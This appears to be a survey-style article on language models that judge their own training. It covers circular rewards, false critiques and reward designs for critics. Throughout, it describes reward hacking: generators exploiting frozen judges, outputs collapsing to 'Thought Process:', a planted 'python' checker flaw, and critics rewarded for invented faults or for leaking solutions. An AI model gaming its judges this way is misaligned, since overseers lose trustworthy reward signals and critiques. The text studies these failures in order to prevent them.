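# Circular rewards and false critiques in language models that judge their own training

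## How a language model comes to be trained on its own judgements

Large language models learn in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers make the model more useful by having it answer questions, scoring the answers, and using an algorithm to adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model that developers have fitted to people's preferences. Some developers now get part of the score from a language model that reads and judges the answer, and in some systems this judge is the same model that is being trained.

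Self-judging means that the reward comes from the model in training, a copy of it or a closely related model. The rewards may reflect only what the model already treats as right, so that its mistakes survive training or grow stronger. A model rewarded for criticising answers may also learn to produce criticisms that look useful but are false.

Training a language model on a model's judgements is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it goes back at least to *Constitutional AI* (2022). That paper describes how Anthropic trained an assistant without human labels for harmful content. A feedback model compared answers using about sixteen written principles, while people still labelled helpfulness. One stated motive was to "scale supervision" by having AI systems help supervise other AI systems. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024),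 researchers at Google then extended the idea to summarisation and helpfulness. In their simplest version, a language model scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the reward.

### Why a model does the judging

When a task has a known answer, a program can check the model's output without a judge. It can extract the final answer and compare it with a reference, or run generated code against unit tests. Training on the results of these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces to the Tülu 3 training recipe. RLVR is inexpensive, needs no new human labels, and drove much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

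Training against answer keys works only for tasks that have them. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) give the examples of creative writing and long research reports, where many different responses can satisfy the same request and a response may be fluent but incomplete, or well grounded but badly organised. Mathematical proofs are also hard to check this way, because they often have no final number to compare. Even when there is one, a model can reach it through flawed logic or lucky errors, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. People could grade such work, but in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that grading costs more as the reasoning gets longer, and that graders may need a model's help to find the errors when problems approach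 expert difficulty.

So developers train models to judge responses. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a typical account. Its developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers, so they built a judge that reasons over two responses, scores both and ranks them. The judge has 26 billion parameters and scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. But models also produced the labels in that comparison, and the developers had not checked the judge against the preferences of people who use Indian languages.

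Models also do some of the checking where an answer key exists, because a string-matching program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study in which rule-based checkers for mathematics were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but rejected between 7% and 14% of the correct ones. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) kept rules for logic, instruction following and code, and used model-based checkers for science and mathematics, which improved results by 2.0% on average over a standard rule-based checker. Judging an answer is much easier with a reference to compare it with than with only the question. The trouble described below mostly affects judges that have no reference.

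### Generator, judge and critic

Three roles recur in this work. The generator produces the answer, and is also called the actor, the proposer, the prover or, in debate experiments, Alice. The judge turns the answer into a verdict or score that serves as the reward. The critic states in words what is wrong with the answer, and is called the verifier in work on proofs and Bob in work on debate. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier that acts as both critic and judge in a single output, where it summarises the faults in a proof and then scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Kim and colleagues separate the roles, so that a critic comments, the generator revises, and a judge scores the exchange.

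One model can fill all the roles. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score its own answers and learn from the best and worst of them. Developers have since used the method in training large commercial systems. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek used its model's own judgements, with voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model judges its own answers to hard-to-verify tasks using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging as well as its answering. The developers say this design makes scoring robust with only a small set of human annotations.

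Developers can also use a copy of the generator as the judge. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the generator's weights to compare several lines of reasoning pair by pair. Each line's reward is its average result against the others plus an ordinary reward for a correct final answer. Freezing the copy keeps the standard fixed, but the generator can learn to exploit a fixed standard. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on a related reward, the model's own measured confidence in its answer. The generator had learned to exploit a frozen scorer by about training step 100, whereas a scorer that changed along with the generator held up for all 150 steps of the run. Longer runs elsewhere collapsed even with a changing scorer, so neither choice looks safe by itself. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a similar judge, which its developers made by further training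 an earlier stage of their own model.

The remaining arrangement uses a separate, weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems. The generator began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers chose a weaker judge because they regard a previous-generation model judging the next one as a natural way for AI development to proceed. The two models are still only partly separate, because they have similar architectures and training data.

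### From a verdict to a changed model

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to update a model's weights using a judge's verdicts. A widely used version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The generator writes a group of answers to one question, and the judge scores each. To get each answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token slightly more probable in answers with a positive advantage and slightly less probable in those with a negative one. The algorithm also limits each update and penalises moving far from a reference copy of the model. Suppose the judge accepts two of eight answers, scoring them 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73, even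 if it is wrong, and each rejected one about −0.58. If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, is a simpler method that trains on preference pairs. The judge only picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference copy of the model, usually the model as it stood before this round. Let a be the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference, and let b be the same quantity for the rejected answer. The loss on the pair is −log σ(β(a − b)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly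 training keeps the model close to the reference. Both a and b start at zero. The push to separate the answers weakens as a rises above b and grows if a falls below b. When a model judges its own answers, the pair can be the ones it scored highest and lowest.

A single training loop can use both methods. Kim and colleagues train their critic with GRPO on several critiques of the same draft, and their generator with DPO on pairs in which a revised answer beats the draft it came from.

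In both procedures, correctness affects training only through the verdict, so GRPO, in Gupta and Joshi's words, "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". Reward hacking occurs when the verdict doesn't match the goal, and the measured reward rises while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example. A model must replace each of six digits with a pair of symbols and join the pairs together, but the program checks only the last pair. A fully correct answer and one in which only the last pair is correct earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour doing the whole task. Language-model judges can fail in stranger ways. Some accept text that only opens like careful reasoning, and in one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training against such a judge ended with 94% of the model's outputs consisting of the words "Thought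 Process:".

To observe reward hacking, a researcher needs a second measurement that is not used in training. Kenton and colleagues kept the true answers out of training and tracked how well the judge's verdicts correlated with them. Their working definition of reward hacking was a fall in this correlation. Without true answers, a researcher has only the reward curve, which rises in both good and bad runs.

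### Circularity and false critique

A reward is circular when the judge's verdict carries no information about an answer's correctness beyond what the generator's weights already contain. For example, a model might wrongly add probabilities and calculate the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses as 100%. When the same model judges this answer, it repeats the mistake and accepts the answer. If the generator happens to produce the right answer, 75%, the judge rejects it. Without any malfunction in the system, GRPO then makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

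*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) states the limit formally. Let X be the capability the model is meant to acquire, P the model's parameters in one round, Q the training data the model makes from them, and P′ the parameters after training on Q. Write I(P; X) for the mutual information between P and X, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If neither the making of the data nor the training uses any signal about X from elsewhere, then

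I(P′; X) ≤ I(P, Q; X) = I(P; X).

The inequality is the standard theorem that processing a variable cannot increase the information it contains about something else. The equality holds because Q comes from P and random noise. The limit still applies when the judge is a frozen copy of the model, since the copy contains only the information the model had when it was copied. The limit does not apply to a reference answer or a test result, because neither comes only from P and random noise.

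The theorem limits the information in the weights, but not how well the model uses it. A model may have enough information to solve a problem and still answer badly most of the time, and a circular reward can then help by making its better answers more frequent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer raised a small mathematics model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 12.9 to 40.2. However, a circular reward cannot correct an error on which the generator and judge agree. Yang and colleagues write that such rewards can reinforce mistakes that the model's outputs share.

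Circularity is also a matter of degree. A judge from another developer adds some independent information, but because models make similar mistakes, several judges add less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

A false critique is a criticism that names a fault the answer does not have, or that presents a real but irrelevant fault as decisive. False critiques arise because training can reward a critic without checking whether its criticism is true. Shao and colleagues, for example, first rewarded their proof verifier only for following the required format and for giving a score close to an expert's. The score part of the reward was 1 minus the distance between the two scores. If a proof divides by zero in line seven and the expert gave it 0, a verifier that also gives it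 0 gets the full reward, even if it wrongly claims that line three is missing a case.

The reward in this example is not circular, because it rests on an expert's label that the model in training cannot influence, yet false critiques are still rewarded. A judge that outputs only "accept" or "reject" writes no critiques, but it may be entirely circular. Circularity depends on where the information in the verdict comes from, whereas false critiques result from what the critic is rewarded for. Better labels for the final score would not stop the critic from inventing the fault in line three, and a critic that described faults as honestly as its weights allow would still accept the addition of probabilities in the coin problem.

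### What a noisy judge does to a set of answers

A little arithmetic shows how much a judge's mistakes matter. Suppose a share p of the generator's answers is correct. The judge accepts a share t of the correct answers, its true-positive rate, and a share f of the wrong ones, its false-positive rate. Out of all answers, the judge then accepts pt that are correct and (1 − p)f that are wrong. If training keeps only the accepted answers, the correct share among them is

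pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Filtering helps when this exceeds p, the share before filtering. Dividing both sides by p and multiplying out gives t > pt + (1 − p)f, and subtracting pt from both sides gives (1 − p)t > (1 − p)f. So, as long as some answers are right and some are wrong, filtering helps only if t exceeds f. If the judge accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, filtering shrinks the dataset without raising the share of right answers.

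Now suppose half the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Accepted correct answers make up 45% of all answers and accepted wrong ones 15%, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 50% of all answers. Suppose the generator then gets no better at the task but learns to write wrong answers the judge likes, until the judge accepts 85% of them (f = 0.85). Accepted wrong answers now make up 42.5% of all answers, so only about 51% of the accepted answers are correct and judging barely helps. The share of answers the judge accepts, which is the denominator of the formula, has risen from 60% to 87.5%, so the reward rises without any improvement at the task.

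The share of accepted answers that are correct also depends on the generator's starting accuracy. On a harder task where only one answer in ten is correct, the original judge (t = 0.9, f = 0.3) accepts a set that is just 25% correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that if each judge trained its own generator, a difference between judges in this share may reflect the generators as much as the judges.

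Reinforcement learning also depends on the gap between t and f. Correct answers receive an average reward of t and wrong answers an average reward of f, so the difference is t − f. Gupta and Joshi show that if errors in the reward are random among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, this difference scales the learning signal before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The model learns if the difference is positive, drifts aimlessly if it is zero, and collapses if it is negative. In the example, the difference falls from 0.6 to 0.05, which leaves a twelfth of the original signal.

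Random errors do less harm than errors that depend on the text of the answer, because a generator can learn to cause the second kind. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted a flaw in a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The false-positive rate, f, depends on which wrong answers the generator writes, so it can rise as training changes those answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such a rise in a model that trained on its own verdicts. False critiques can also lower t, the share of correct answers accepted, by persuading the judge to reject correct answers. Unless f falls at least in proportion, a larger share of the accepted answers will then be wrong.

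Researchers have proposed three main answers. The first, bootstrapping, trains a checker on a small set of trusted labels, then uses its verdicts to label new data for the next checker and generator. The second keeps using outside evidence that the trained model cannot influence, such as a reference answer, a unit test or an expert's label. The third trains the generator against an opponent, as in debate, where a critic earns reward for persuading the judge that the answer is wrong.

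## How a critic comes to be rewarded for false critiques

A reference answer or a unit test can show whether an answer is right, but critiques rarely come with a similar check. Someone has to go back to the answer to see whether the faults named in the critique are really there. Developers therefore reward critics for something easier to measure that often accompanies a true criticism, such as a correct score or a better second draft. Each of these measures also rewards some false critiques, and which ones it rewards depends on the measure.

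### Matching a known score

The simplest reward compares the critic's score with one that experts gave. For example, the first proof verifier that Shao and colleagues trained earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| when it gave a score of s′ to a proof that experts had scored s. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error.

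Suppose a proof has a true score of 0.5 because it skips the small case n = 1, and the verifier writes four reviews of it. The last column gives each review's advantage under GRPO, given a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Fault named in the review | Score given | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The real one: the case n = 1 is missing | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| An invented one: a division by zero | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
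| The real one: the case n = 1 is missing | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Training makes the invented division by zero more likely by the same amount as the real fault. It also makes the third review less likely. That review describes the proof correctly but overstates how serious the omission is, and the negative advantage applies to all of its text, including the accurate description. On a flawless proof, a verifier that invents a fault usually loses reward because it lowers its score too.

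The same formula can also reward an unsure verifier for giving a middle score. Suppose the verifier puts a 40% chance on a true score of 0, 20% on 0.5 and 40% on 1. A score of 0.5 then earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5. But 0.5 is the score for a proof with minor errors, so the review has to name one to justify it. Training therefore pushes the unsure verifier towards naming a minor error, whether or not it has found one. Shao and colleagues responded by adding a meta-verifier, a model that checks the faults the verifier names.

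Judges often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied judges that criticise two answers and pick the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge for picking the answer that people preferred. This is score matching with only two possible scores, so a judge that guesses is right half the time. Among correct picks, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained for the task. In mathematics, the researchers found that models very rarely reached a right answer by invalid reasoning, because there are too many possible answers for a guess to succeed often.

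In one example, the judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly preferred the first, but said that both were factually accurate and the first was better organised. The human annotator had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. Gemini decided which critiques were flawed by comparing them with critiques that people had written, so the percentages include true but trivial criticisms as well as false ones.

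Choosing training examples by their verdicts leads to the same problem. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to imitate about 10,000 critiques selected for their correct verdicts. The critic judged 80.6% of answers to the AIME 2025 competition problems correctly, up from 51.8% before this training. But revising answers with its critiques raised the generator's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The researchers found that critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, and that their advice was often too vague to act on.

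### Rating the critique on its own

Another approach is to have someone read and rate the critique. OpenAI's early work on critics relied on people for this. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. The models' critiques helped human reviewers notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. The models had no reward to exploit because they only imitated examples.

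*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic called CriticGPT, which was trained against a reward model fitted to people's ratings of critiques of computer code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. A critic that listed more problems found more of the real bugs but also invented more. The researchers could adjust this trade-off when generating critiques, but they could not remove it. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

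A rating of this kind rewards an invented bug whenever the rater does not check it, and checking takes work. Using a model instead of a human rater costs less, but the model has to do the same checking. Kim and colleagues tested this type of reward. Their judge reads the task, the answer and the critique, then rates the critique from 1 to 10 on specificity, actionability, priority, faithfulness to the answer, coverage and constructiveness. The reward is the average of the six scores, and only faithfulness concerns whether the fault is real. Suppose a critique invents a fault but describes it precisely and explains how to fix it. Even if the judge notices the invention and gives 1 for faithfulness, scores of 9 on the other five criteria bring the average to 7.7. A true but loosely worded critique that gets 10 for faithfulness and 6 on the other criteria averages 6.7.

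The judge may well fail to detect a false critique. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and asked three models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 36 of them, GPT-5 mini on 24 and GPT-4o mini on 13. When the models instead compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique of the same answers, agreement rose to 45, 42 and 36. The sample is small, but all three models improved considerably, which suggests that they had struggled because they had no reference to check the critiques against.

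A critique can also receive a high rating without being useful. Kim and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one without changing the drafts or revisers. The judge rated the larger critic's comments 0.10 to 0.17 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the revised answers improved by less than 0.1 points, and two of the three revisers followed the comments less closely. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the reviser largely did so. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the score for how well the reviser followed it was lower, at 3.50 against 8.75.

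Training directly on such ratings gives similar results. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train critics on a 72-billion-parameter model's picks of the better of two critiques. These critics wrote fuller analyses, but their suggestions were often vague, and they sometimes criticised the wrong thing or made incorrect claims. Human raters preferred their critiques to those of two untrained models, but the revisions based on them were no better.

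### Paying for a better revision

If a critique's appearance is a poor guide to its quality, a developer can have the generator revise its answer after reading the critique, and give the critic a higher reward when the revision is better. In Yu and colleagues' version, refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO), the generator writes five revisions for each critique. A judge compares each revision with the original draft twice, swapping their order the second time. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge rates the revision better, 0.5 if it rates the two equal and 0 if it rates the revision worse. The critique's reward, called critique utility (CU), is the average of the ten scores.

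The approach produces useful critics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, generators scored 42.1% before revising, 54.4% after revising without a critic, and 71.0% after revising with an RCO-trained critic built on Llama 3 8B. The same model that had supplied the training reward checked these answers against the known ones. On MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks checked by unit tests, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 41.1% with the critic and to 37.2% without one.

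A critic can be rewarded for a false critique because the reviser may improve the answer for reasons unrelated to the critique. In the same study, GPT-4 compared revised answers with the originals across five kinds of task, on a scale where 50 would mean that revisions won as often as they lost. Revision scored 72.6 without a critic and between 78.8 and 84.3 with RCO critics. Revision alone therefore produced about two thirds to four fifths of the gain over 50 seen with RCO critics.

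Improvement that happens regardless of the critique does not distort training by itself. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a bonus shared by every critique of a draft disappears. RCO uses a different training rule with the same property. For each critique c, it fits the trained critic's probability p′(c) to the starting critic's probability p(c) so that

log(p′(c) / p(c)) = CU(c)/β − log Z,

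where β controls how far the critic may move and Z is the average of exp(CU/β) over the critiques of that draft. If every CU rises by the same amount k, then log Z rises by k/β and the right-hand side stays the same.

Chance can distort the critic's reward. Suppose a critic writes four useless critiques of one draft, and the reviser happens to do well after the second. If the judge gives that revision a score of 1 and rates the others equal to the draft, the rewards are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. GRPO then gives the second critique an advantage of about +1.73, the same as if it alone had found a real fault. Such accidents partly average out over many drafts, but they add noise, and a false critique that the reviser ignores brings the critic no penalty. RCO's five revisions per critique reduce the noise but require more computation.

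A critic can also earn the reward by including the correct solution in its critique. The reviser then only has to copy it, whatever the critique claims about the original solution. For this reason, Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked giving away the solution when they prepared their training examples.

A false critique can still be rewarded even if the revised answer is tested perfectly. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for computer code with a method called CTRL. The critic received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its unit tests and 0 otherwise. On a set of hard programming problems, one round of criticism raised the share of correct programs from 7.9% to 11.8%, while self-criticism by the untrained model raised it to 8.4%. Revision made 0.85% of programs go from right to wrong,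 compared with 1.82% under self-criticism.

In these results, the critic cannot influence the tests, but the tests check the program, not the critique. If the critic blames a sorting step that works, and the reviser's complete rewrite passes the tests, the critic still receives full reward. Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues also gave the critic example critiques to imitate. For programs that had failed completely, the examples recommended starting from scratch, which can be good advice even when the critic doesn't know what went wrong.

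### Rewarding the verdict and the revision together

When a critic cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, rewarding it for the revised answer can push it towards approving everything or criticising everything. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, observed both. They first rewarded a critic whenever the revised answer was correct. It became too cautious, keeping right answers right but rarely fixing wrong ones. They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revision was wrong. That critic became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but also making more right ones wrong.

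The rewards can lead a critic in opposite directions, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 66% of first drafts are correct, close to the smallest generator's accuracy on GSM8K in the study. Suppose also that a reviser, when told that a draft is wrong, fixes 20% of wrong drafts and spoils 30% of correct ones. These two rates are illustrative. The table gives the average reward for a critic that treats every draft alike.

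| Reward | Approve every draft | Criticise every draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for a correct revision | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 1 for a repair, 0.2 for keeping a right answer | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Under the second reward, the critic gets more reward by claiming a fault in every draft, although two thirds of those claims are false. Xi and colleagues also tried rewarding the change in correctness from draft to revision, and this critic was too cautious as well. The calculation gives the same result for this reward because the draft's correctness is fixed before the critic writes, so subtracting it does not change which critique gets more reward.

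Their fix trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the draft matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving far from the first-stage critic. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4%, while a critic trained with CTRL's reward raised it to 53.9%. Their critic's verdicts were correct 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for CTRL's. When the researchers removed the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage for a smaller critic, its verdict accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.7%.

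RefCritic combines the same two signals differently. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. If it correctly calls a draft wrong, it also earns a bonus proportional to the share of revisions that are correct. A critic that finds fault with a correct answer earns nothing, however good the revision. Tang and colleagues first trained with the verdict reward alone and then added the bonus. In this second phase, accuracy after revision on AIME 2025 rose from 18.5% to 21.2% for a generator based on Qwen2.5 14B. For a stronger reasoning model, it rose from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME 2025 but fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME 2024. The second phase also added training, so the bonus may not account for all of the difference.

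*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents SCOP, a method with an explicit penalty for false critiques. One model solves a problem, criticises its solution and then writes several corrections. The reward for the critique is the share of corrections that are right, plus a term h. In the basic version, h is −1 if the model claims a fault in a correct solution or finds none in an incorrect one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model solves the problem correctly and invents a fault in its critique, but ignores the critique and keeps the correct answer in all eight corrections. The penalty lowers the reward for that critique from 1 to 0.

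Bao and colleagues compared three versions of h. Accuracy was lowest with the penalty alone, higher with a bonus for correct verdicts, and highest with both, averaging 78.5% with a model based on Qwen2.5 7B. With that model, the full method corrected more wrong solutions than any other method in the comparison. It also changed the most solutions from right to wrong, 6.4%, so the penalty had not stopped the model from making its own correct solutions wrong. With a second model, based on DeepSeek-Math 7B, the full method changed 3.0% from right to wrong, the lowest share in the comparison.

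All three repairs discourage the critic from attacking a correct answer, but they do little to stop it from misdiagnosing a wrong one. If a solution goes wrong in step four and the critique places the error in step two, the verdict that the solution is wrong is still correct. Critique-RL and RefCritic therefore reward the critique, and SCOP's penalty does not apply. If the reviser then solves the problem from scratch, the critique receives the revision reward too. The repairs also depend on knowing whether the first answer was right, so they cannot be used directly on essays or research reports.

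### Scoring the whole exchange

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues published a reward for such open-ended work, the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, or TAISCORE. A judge reads the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revised answer together. It rates four things from 1 to 10: whether the critique is accurate, specific and important; whether the reviser followed it; whether the answer improved on the point the critique raised; and whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the instruction. The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. It uses no fixed formula for this score, but it has instructions to give low scores to vague or unfaithful critiques, and to revisions that improve the answer for reasons unrelated to the critique.

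In principle, this closes two of the earlier loopholes. A plausible critique that the reviser cannot use should score poorly, and so should an irrelevant critique followed by a lucky revision. To test this, the researchers trained three critics from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. One used TAISCORE as its reward, one used the average of the six quality ratings, and one used only a comparison of the revised answer with the draft. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, supplied all the rewards.

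They then gave each critic's comments to the same reviser, with the same drafts, and scored the results on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks with an automatic evaluator. In three control conditions, the reviser received either no critique, a generic request to improve qualities such as clarity and relevance, or a TAISCORE critique of a different draft. The drafts scored 72.33 on average.

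| Feedback given to the reviser | Score after revision | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAISCORE critique of another draft (shuffled) | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for outcome only | 74.44 | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.11 | +2.78 |

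An empty critique would therefore be followed by a gain about a third as large as the best critic's and almost half as large as the outcome-only critic's. A developer who judged critics by the improvement in revised answers would credit them with a good deal of improvement that the reviser makes unaided. Subtracting the gain without a critique leaves 1.81 points for the TAISCORE critic, 1.14 for the outcome-only critic and 0.93 for the quality-rated one, which makes the differences between the rewards look larger.

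The shuffled critiques did worse than no critique, so detailed but irrelevant comments seem to hinder the reviser. This also shows that the TAISCORE critic's advantage came from comments that fitted the particular draft, not from their general style. But a comment can fit the draft and still be false. For example, a critic could call a strong ending abrupt, and the reviser could still improve the story by rewriting that ending. The study did not count how often the critics named faults that were not there.

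The differences between the three critics were smaller once the generator had learned from the revisions through DPO. Tested without a critic, the generator scored 75.96 on WritingBench after training with the TAISCORE critic, 75.63 with the outcome-only critic and 75.18 with the quality-rated one. Training with TAISCORE also gave the highest scores on the other five measures, which covered long-form writing and research reports. On one of the writing measures the gap was wide, with 53.8 for TAISCORE and 45.1 for the outcome-only critic, but on several others it was smaller than the reported standard deviation. Those deviations were calculated from three sets of outputs by the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

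The critic also helped a generator more when it had trained with that generator. Two critics, each trained with a different smaller generator, raised the 8-billion-parameter generator's score by 2.29 and 2.75 points, while one trained with the 8-billion-parameter generator itself raised it by 3.63. Three rounds of alternately training the critic and the generator brought the score to 76.72.

TAISCORE still depends on a model's judgment. If the judge and the critic both wrongly rate a passage as weak, the judge will find that the critique identified a real fault, that the reviser followed it and that the passage improved. Kim and colleagues checked whether the scores were peculiar to their judge by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, rescore 800 exchanges, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges' top choices overlapped on 89.5% of prompts. When each judge preferred one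 of two critiques, they preferred the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

That is reasonable agreement, but the exchanges came from Qwen3-8B before any critic training. A critic trained against a judge may learn to write comments that the judge scores wrongly, and we can infer little about those comments from agreement measured before training. Rescoring exchanges from the end of training would test this directly.

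The human evaluation supports the method as a whole more than it supports the TAISCORE reward. Three students compared final answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the TAISCORE-trained generator to the original one on 42 prompts and the original on 3. They also preferred it, 35 to 7, to a generator trained with the untrained gpt-oss-120B critic, and they preferred the version with alternating training to the single-stage version 36 to 5. The students did not compare TAISCORE with the outcome-only or quality-rated rewards, so the evidence that it is the better reward comes entirely from automatic scores. They also did not see the critiques, so they could not judge whether the critiques were true.

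### Comparing with human critiques

The remaining reward compares the content of the critique with what a person wrote about the same answers. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences between two answers. A model extracts the main points from the judge's critique and the human one, and counts how many match. Recall is the share of the human's points that the critique includes, and precision is the share of the critique's points that the human also made. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

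The researchers first tried recall as the reward. The model learned to produce many criticisms, and the reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell. Recall doesn't penalize extra points. If a person made two points, a critique with twenty points that include both has a recall of 1, while a critique that makes just one of the two points has a recall of 0.5. Precision reverses the order, since the long critique scores 0.1 and the short one 1. Their F1 scores are about 0.18 and 0.67.

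Switching to F1 solved this problem, but another appeared in longer runs. The model began to repeat identical critiques, its outputs became extremely long, and the overlap reward climbed while its choices between answers became less accurate. Repetition can raise F1 if each copy of a matching point counts separately. Suppose a person made two points, and the model's critique matches one of them and adds three others. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. If the model states the matching point five times, five of its eight points match, so precision rises to 0.63 and F1 to 0.56. Wang and colleagues then instructed the model that computes the overlap to check for repeated arguments first.

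In the final version, the judge earns 1 for choosing the answer that people preferred, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. It earns no bonus after a wrong choice. The bonus improved accuracy on all seven test sets, for example from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3. With the bonus, the judge's critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without it. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, and "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer.

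A judge can still earn reward for false critiques when the reward uses an F1 threshold. If a person made one point, and the judge makes that point and invents another, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, which earns the full bonus. The judge can also lose reward for a true critique, because a real fault that the person did not mention lowers precision as much as an invented one.

Human critiques are expensive too, and most preference datasets have none. When Wang and colleagues gave the bonus only on data with human critiques, the judge did worse than with no bonus. They therefore trained another model to predict the reward for the rest of the data. A frozen version of this model became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training. It stayed accurate only when the researchers kept retraining it on new critiques of the human-annotated examples.

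## The case for bootstrapping from a small trusted start

Wang and colleagues needed human annotations throughout training to keep their critique-scoring model accurate. Supporters of bootstrapping want to use human labels mainly at the start, to train a first checker that can then label harder examples for training later checkers.

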